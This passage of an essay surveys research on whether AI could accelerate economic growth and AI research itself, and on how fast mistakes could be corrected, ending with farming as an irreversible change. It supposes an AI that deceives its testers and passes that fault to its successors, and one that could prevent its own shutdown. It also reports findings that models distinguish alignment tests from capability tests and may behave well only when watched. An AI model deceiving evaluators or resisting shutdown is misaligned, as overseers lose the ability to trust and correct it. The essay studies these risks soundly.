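| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | – |
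| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, though not always from the start. In cancer research, it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Computer chips combine a steep fall in research productivity with the lowest positive β in the table. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, and β is the second rate divided by the first. Productivity fell steeply because companies hired researchers so quickly that they used up the easier ideas sooner, not because ideas about chips ran out unusually fast. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

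The result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a fixed percentage improvement, so an invention that raises corn yields by one bushel an acre counts for less when yields are already high. They concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But percentage growth is the right measure for the question of acceleration.

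These figures also imply that growth could slow. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, far faster than the population, and no country can keep moving a larger share of its people into research forever. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year and β were 3.4, technology would grow by 0.3% a year in the long run. Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible for this reason.

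### How AI could restore the loop

Roodman points out that falling research productivity doesn't rule out a new acceleration, because technology is only one of the inputs to production. If higher output also funds more of the other inputs, total output can accelerate even while each researcher achieves less.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) work out when this happens. They assume that AI can replace human workers, so output can buy more AI workers as well as more machines. They use a β of about 3.1, taken from the 2020 version of the Bloom study.

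Suppose spending on machines, AI workers and research all grows by 10% a year. Technology then grows in the long run by 10% divided by 3.1, or about 3.2%, according to the idea-production equation. If twice as many machines and AI workers produce twice as much, their growth adds another 10% to output. Output then grows by about 13.2%, faster than its inputs. The economy can therefore increase its investment by more than 10% the next year, and growth accelerates.

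The same calculation shows why ordinary machines have not had this effect. If labour accounts for 70% of production and the number of workers does not respond to output, 10% more machines raise output by only 3%. Even if research required only money, better technology would add at most another 3.2%. Output would then grow by 6.2%, less than the 10% increase in machines, so growth would slow rather than accelerate.

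In general, let b be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1%, with technology unchanged. Growth accelerates if:

b + 1/β > 1

With β at 3.1, growth accelerates only if b is above 0.68. In this model, growth would accelerate even if fixed resources such as land accounted for almost a third of production.

Davidson describes a new loop in which ideas would increase output, more output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Because the AI systems would do research, spending output on them would directly add researchers. AI workers could also multiply much faster than people, who take about twenty years to raise and educate.

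Growth could become very fast even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware worth about $15,000 could match the computation of a human brain. If software used that computation as efficiently as a brain does, and each system did the work of an average US worker, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. To grow that fast while investing 10%, it would need hardware that cost less than about $5,600 per worker. Much of this result depends on the estimate of the brain's computation, which is only a best guess.

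Both works define explosive growth as gross world product growing more than 30% a year, enough to double output about every two years and eight months. Trammell and Korinek review growth models and find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research alone might not be enough, so AI that speeds up AI research would not necessarily produce explosive growth in the rest of the economy.

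Much of this argument depends on AI doing all or nearly all the work. It also depends on the number of workers, human or artificial, being a main cause of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a rival view that institutions such as property rights matter more. If that view is right, a larger workforce would probably raise growth less than their models imply.

### What if AI can do only half the work?

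Suppose AI does half of all tasks without limit, but the other half stay as they are. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one thing can make up for less of another. At an elasticity below 1, every task is essential, so the tasks AI doesn't do limit total output, just as a shortage of wheels limits how many cars a factory can make, however many engines it has.

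Take an elasticity of 0.5, and let X be the output of the half that AI does and Z the output of the other half, both starting at 1. Total output Y is then given by:

1/Y = ½ × 1/X + ½ × 1/Z

With Z fixed at 1, total output rises as follows:

| Output of the automated half | Total output | Automated half's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
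| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

When half of the tasks are automated, output only doubles. The products of the automated half become so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the tasks that did not improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), if tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

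| Share automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third (computer-based work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They also cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 by the economist Alwyn Young, but that is for substitution between capital and labour. A small error in the elasticity between tasks could change the predicted gain from modest to huge, especially once AI does most of them, and nobody has measured it in an economy where machines do most of the thinking.

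Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19% if AI replaces 50% of the economy's inputs, but the table shows that a gain of this size corresponds to replacing a third of them. Jones and Tonetti get roughly the same gain by automating half of labour. Labour receives about two-thirds of national income, so half of it is about a third of the economy.

The formula also leaves out the people and machines that automation frees. In the half-and-half example, if they could all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, Z would double and total output would quadruple. Retraining is slow and many people would be worse at their new jobs, so total output would probably grow by a factor of between two and four.

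Either way, this is a one-time rise in the level of output, not a lasting acceleration in growth. If the rise doubled output over twenty years, annual growth would be about 3.5 percentage points higher during those years and would then fall back. While it lasted, the rise would be very hard to distinguish from the start of explosive growth.

### Is there a last bottleneck?

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the modern version of the bottleneck argument. They treated AI as the latest form of automation, which has gone on for centuries while growth stayed fairly stable. That history is the best evidence for their argument, because anyone who expects AI to speed up growth has to explain why engines and computers didn't. Desktop computers have roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth did not rise. But the three economists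 also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation had contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker, so the firm gains nothing at first but benefits later because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have been lost.

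The paper dates automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step it calls heroic. If automation happened at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between the annual improvement rates of machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

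Even the first simulation eventually leads to growth far above 2%. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the long-run growth rate is:

growth rate = Φn / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, growth climbs to 19% a year, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see it. The result is also sensitive to both values. With Φ at 0.90 the formula gives 9%, and with Φ at 1 or more growth explodes. If Φ is 0.95 but the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero.

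In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. His argument holds even if machines can eventually do every task, as long as the last ones take a long time to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

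People who expect AI to accelerate growth can reply that once AGI exists, human labour is by definition no longer a bottleneck, except where customers insist on a person or the law requires one. Land, energy and the time it takes to build things might still hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. This is fair, since a limit that stopped output at a hundred times today's level would still leave room for about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. But their condition for acceleration assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between fixed resources and everything else. With a lower elasticity, a scarce resource would eventually stop the acceleration, however small its share of costs is today.

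*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field helps others, while higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Unlike the half-and-half example, this model lets the set of unautomated tasks keep shrinking, and if it shrinks quickly enough, bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity.

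### What economists forecast

The most cautious well-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In 2024 he suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. If AI saved 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the total gain would be 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year over ten years. The strength of this approach is that anyone who wants a larger number has to say which tasks AI will take over and how much money that will save.

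Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method but questioned some of his figures, and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. That would be a large change, since total factor productivity in US private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950. The method is less useful for the longer run, because it assumes a fixed list of affected tasks, while AI keeps adding to that list.

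Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. It gives the 2040 growth rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario as 13%, which is higher than in their preliminary draft of March 2026.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year added to TFP growth over a decade |
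| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year added to TFP growth over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computers | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Davidson | 30% chance of explosive growth this century, given sufficiently advanced AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century |

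In a survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The experts saw growth data for the twentieth century but not for earlier centuries, and the survey did not mention advanced AI. It is therefore better evidence of what economists expect by default than of what they would think after considering the argument.

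Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes the gap between economists and AI optimists largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. If they are right, further progress on AI benchmarks alone will not settle the disagreement.

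### What the evidence shows so far

AI is now improving very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5%. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

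This is direct evidence against any forecast that assumes AI will remain useful for only a small fraction of office work. It is weaker evidence about growth, because a client still has to find out which projects the AI has done badly, and because many jobs lack the clear brief and finished product of a freelance project.

The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI could do 41.3% of all computer-based work, in unlimited quantity, and such work makes up a third of the economy. AI would then have automated about 14% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain in output of about 7% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 16% with an elasticity of 0.5. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 0.6 or 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be welcome but far short of a growth explosion.

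When Jones published his essay in summer 2026, the long-run output record showed no clear break, and US income per person still closely followed a trend of 2% annual growth. This is only weak evidence against a future acceleration, because new technologies take a long time to spread. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities.

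The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that if computers could replace other inputs easily enough to cause one, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital should be taking a growing share of income. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

Capital's share of income, one of these indicators, has since become harder to dismiss. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use for US private business, it was 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. But most of the rise since 2000 came before AI agents could do much paid work, and other changes, such as higher profits for dominant firms, could also explain it.

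### Signs of a new acceleration

A few years of strong growth would not be enough to show that growth was accelerating again. US productivity grew strongly between 1996 and 2004, when businesses were adopting the internet, but the economist Robert Gordon regards that surge as temporary. Fast growth in a poor country is not good evidence either, since it can come from copying technology that already exists elsewhere.

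A better sign would be income per person in the richest countries growing well above 2% a year for more than a decade, with the growth rate still rising at the end. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious almost at once, but a rise from 2% to 3% would be hard to recognise while it was happening. After ten years, income would be only about 10% above the old trend, and a strong boom could account for much of that.

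Some indicators might move before total output does. If the loop from output to researchers is working again, companies should be spending a growing share of their revenue on AI that does research, and new drugs, better crops and cheaper energy should arrive faster as a result. More research papers would not be enough evidence, since Bloom and colleagues found that research effort can multiply while the rate of improvement stays the same. The share of income that goes to human workers should also fall, and the prices of things that only people can do should stop rising relative to everything else, since a continued rise would mean the bottlenecks remain.

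GDP could also leave out part of the change. If AI helped researchers extend healthy life by several decades, most of the benefit would not appear in GDP.

The fast scenarios will be testable soon. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of an economy that improves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. If the United States is still growing at around 2% per person in the early 2030s, that scenario is wrong, at least about the timing. Their slower scenario is much harder to check. In one version people always remain necessary for some tasks, and in another AI eventually does everything, but growth is almost identical in both for the first 75 years.

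## Would superintelligence develop too fast for mistakes to be corrected?

AI research is a small part of the economy, so it could speed up enormously while income per person in the United States still grew by 2% a year. The speed of that research affects whether mistakes become irreversible, because people can correct an error only if they notice it and act before the next change arrives.

Suppose a company takes four months to discover that its latest AI deceives its testers, and two more months to retrain it. If the company builds one model a year, it can fix the fault before it finishes a successor. But if it uses each model to help build the next and finishes one every two months, it will have three successors by the time the fix is ready, and all of them may have inherited the fault.

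Even then, the company could delete all four models and go back to an older one, unless the new models can prevent it or so much depends on them that nobody will switch them off. Faster development makes it more likely that the company will lose this option before anyone notices the fault, though people could also lose control slowly.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. This argument works for one step, but an intelligence explosion requires many such steps, and Good's famous passage gives no reason why later ones should be as large or as quick as the first.

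Chalmers set out a more careful version with three premises:

1. People will build AI of human-level intelligence before long.
2. AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Superintelligence will follow soon after that.

Prinz (2013) summarises the support for the first two premises. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and whatever method produces human-level AI can probably be extended to produce something better. Prinz mainly worries that humanity may die out long before any of this happens. Chalmers already allowed for this as a defeater, so it limits the conclusion without showing that a premise is false.

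The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

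Chalmers thought this thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries he replied to had concentrated on it.

His argument also allows for a slower transition than readers often assume. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect people to have decades to correct their mistakes.

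### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that artificial agents will improve themselves, increasing their general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it causes a discontinuity in human history. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt that the growth would last.

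One objection is that good ideas become harder to find, which threatens the proportionality thesis. Thorstad's example is computer chips, where research productivity has fallen steeply. But in an intelligence explosion the number of artificial researchers would also multiply, and progress would accelerate if research effort grew faster than the difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues measure how quickly research gets harder as technology improves with a parameter, β. They put it at only 0.2 for chips, which means that companies needed about 15% more researchers after each doubling of chip density to maintain the same rate of progress. If each doubling had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated. The 2020 version of their study gives a β of 3.1 for the whole US economy. At that value, each doubling of technology requires more than eight times as many researchers,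 so progress would slow if research effort only doubled.

The proportionality thesis could also fail because of bottlenecks. A machine that has ideas twice as fast may still have to wait for a computer to test them. This is the weak-link argument about the economy applied to a single laboratory, and whether it holds again depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Thorstad cites physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the cost of energy, to argue against the endless repetition of the third step. Growth must stop somewhere, but Chalmers's conclusion requires only that it stop far above the human level, and there is no obvious reason why human brains should be close to the best that physics permits.

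Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. If the scales used to measure that improvement are the right ones, exponential growth in resources does not bring exponential growth in intelligence. But in chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Nobody has a scale for general intelligence that would settle which kind of measure to use.

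These objections are strong against the claim that an intelligence explosion follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but weaker against a forecast of a few very fast years. That forecast does not require growth to continue for long, and even a few such years could leave too little time to fix a serious error.

### The arithmetic of a software explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) replace the proportionality thesis with a number that researchers can try to measure. Their model assumes that AI does all the research at an AI company and that the company's computing hardware stays fixed. All further progress therefore comes from software, which includes training methods and data as well as code.

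Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the simplest version, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, and no effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the AI researchers can also supply twice as much effort per month. So:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

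If r is 1.5, the next doubling needs about 1.59 times the effort of the previous one and takes 79% as long. If r is 0.7, it needs about 2.69 times the effort and takes 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times as efficient | Time to become a million times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
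| 1.5 | 79% | 4.4 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 4.5 years | 91 years |

If a safety board reviews the company's AI once a month and r is 1.5, software efficiency doubles once before the first meeting and more than three times between the third and fourth. If r is 0.7, the board has more time to study each doubling than it had for the previous one.

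In real research, some effort is wasted when many people or machines work on the same problem, and a fixed supply of computing power limits how much extra thinking helps. If these losses halve the exponent, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last at r = 1.5 and 116% as long at r = 0.7. The losses make both acceleration and deceleration more gradual, but progress still accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

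### How large is r?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They compared the growth of research effort with the pace of software improvement, then adjusted the result for limited computing power and for AI becoming more capable. They give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first.

Software can't improve forever, so their model includes a ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting point, or about 20 to 53 doublings. They lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after three to nine doublings, and progress slows from then on. The ceiling is partly guesswork. They estimate that software could improve about ten-thousandfold before it learned as efficiently as a human, but they have much less evidence about how far it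 could improve beyond that.

Much of the speed in their forecast comes from a jump at the start. They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Progress could therefore slow for some time after the jump and still be much faster than it is today.

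They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time. For comparison, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. They think 30 years of progress in one year would need an entirely new approach to AI. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers.

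The forecast assumes that the supply of computing hardware stays fixed, though in practice it would probably grow and speed the company up. It also assumes that the company never slows down for people to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The forecast therefore estimates how fast a company could go if it did not stop to look for mistakes.

The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments at 1, so better thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If the true value is lower, the need for experiments would eventually limit progress. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

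Estimates of r may also be too high. Some improvements to AI software help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and companies have been making their runs larger every year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this makes software progress look faster than it would be with fixed hardware. He thinks the error is small because companies probably measure progress every few months. In an example with invented numbers, he corrects a yearly efficiency gain of about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. The same proportional correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so even a small error could change whether the model predicts acceleration.

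How quickly AI could improve itself also depends on where software gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI doing research can test a new design on a computer, but it may need people or the outside world to supply new data, which would weaken the loop of AI improving AI. Their experiments were far smaller than the leading companies' training runs, so the proportions may be different at that scale.

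### The case for slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Invention can be fast, but they expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because firms have to reorganise and people rightly demand evidence before they trust a new tool with anything dangerous.

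Slow adoption also gives people time to find mistakes. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate to its developer, but it missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. The hospital could discover this because doctors were still treating patients and could compare the predictions with what happened.

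Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings much more power. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, because chance limits how well anyone can do. If they are right, even a fast software explosion might produce machines with less influence over the world than Good imagined.

Later in 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree, mainly about how likely such AI is in the near future.

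Some evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests (*Notes*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. The longest tasks that AI can reliably finish there are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and the gap has been growing.

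METR also asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster, while people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models have since appeared, but the test illustrates that an AI can be excellent at many parts of research and still add little to a well-explored problem.

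### Progress inside the laboratories in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the recent rate, compared with around three years at the earlier rate, which leaves less time to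 prepare tests for those abilities.

This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, yet the models became far more capable because OpenAI improved the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The earlier trend was slow partly because loss did not capture most of the improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

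OpenAI attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, so the fall is not good evidence that AI has started to improve itself. OpenAI does say that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence about the loop, because METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. It concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the true figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

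AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but this does not speed up research as much as it speeds up coding. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate in July that AI coding tools alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. Some staff estimated in October that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered such answers very weak evidence, since people gave them casually and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. Most of the benefit still comes from AI assisting people rather than doing research alone.

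The doubling is also uncertain because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are the easiest for AI companies to train for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

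A laboratory could move twice as fast without an intelligence explosion. In the r model, the feedback loop closes only when AI does all the research, and partial automation could bring a single speed-up that then levels off. But METR found, without being confident about it, no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. The pace it describes would already halve the time available to correct a mistake.

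A more dramatic example comes from mathematics, where a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859. OpenAI says its own models suddenly began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, and thinks AI research could conceivably see similarly sudden advances as soon as 2027. These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about r, because a mathematician can check a proof without running a large experiment, while an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

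### Will anyone notice in time?

AI companies set thresholds meant to warn them before AI research gets out of control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months later. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If AI development moves at twice its old pace, a four-month delay allows as much progress as eight months did before.

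Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. Other METR researchers found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the situation looks fake. A model that can do this might behave well only when its alignment is being tested, so a good result gives less assurance than it used to.

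Society at large still changes much more slowly. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not change how a hospital is run, and a company that could automate half its office work would still have to decide whom to trust with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that this delay will let people discover many faults while they can still correct them.

But slow adoption protects people only from faults that do no harm until a system is widely used. An AI laboratory can start using its own new model the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers and often without needing a regulator's approval. If that model has a hidden fault and helps to design the next one, the fault can spread through several generations of models before hospitals and other outside customers adopt any of them. Society's slowness may even make matters worse, because courts, legislatures and outside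 inspectors also take time to change.

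## Which past technological changes could not be undone?

Reacting slowly to a new technology does less harm if people can still give it up once they notice a mistake. People could give up many technologies, at least in some places and for some time, but most could not give up farming.

### Farming

People invented farming independently at least six to ten times in the last 12,000 years, according to *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024). Farming probably wasn't a better way to live for the first farmers, so they probably kept it for other reasons.

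*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) estimated how much food energy people obtained per hour of work. It used data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools, and counted the labour of processing grain and replacing what rotted in storage. Cultivation yielded about 1,040 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,660. The foraging figures vary widely, but most of the known biases, such as metal tools and improved crops, favour the farmers.

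The evidence from skeletons is similar but less consistent. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. With a further control for ancestry, the gap was 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance. A review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents, though in some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller. Early farmers were therefore often no better off than foragers, though they were not worse off everywhere.

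Foragers could still have had a reason to start farming. Bowles points out that a forager who plants a small plot gives up only the least rewarding part of foraging, so a little farming can be worthwhile even if living entirely by farming is not.

Farming became a trap only later, as populations grew. It feeds more people per square kilometre than foraging, and settled families can raise more children than families who are always moving. Lenton and Scheffer describe the result as a ratchet. A population small enough to live on wild food can stop farming, but once it has outgrown that supply, going back means that some people starve.

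Kremer estimates that the world had about 150 times as many people in 1700 as in 10,000 BC. Even if foraging could have fed ten times the earlier population, returning to it in 1700 would have left more than 90% of people with nothing to eat. Groups that kept foraging also risked losing their land to farmers, who lived more densely and, Bowles suggests, had stores worth arming themselves to protect.

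Some groups have gone back from farming to foraging. The Mlabri, a group of about 300 people in northern Thailand and Laos, lived until recently by hunting, gathering and some barter. Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005), in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, found no variation in a stretch of maternally inherited DNA from 58 of them, and the same type occurs among nearby farmers. They infer that a few people left a farming community 500 to 800 years ago and took up foraging. Waters (2005), in *Comment on "Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group"*, thinks it is misleading to treat farming and foraging as alternatives, because most groups in these highlands combine them. Oota and colleagues also mention the Polynesians of the Chatham Islands and New Zealand's South Island, who gave up farming because tropical crops would not grow there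 and the sea provided plenty of food.

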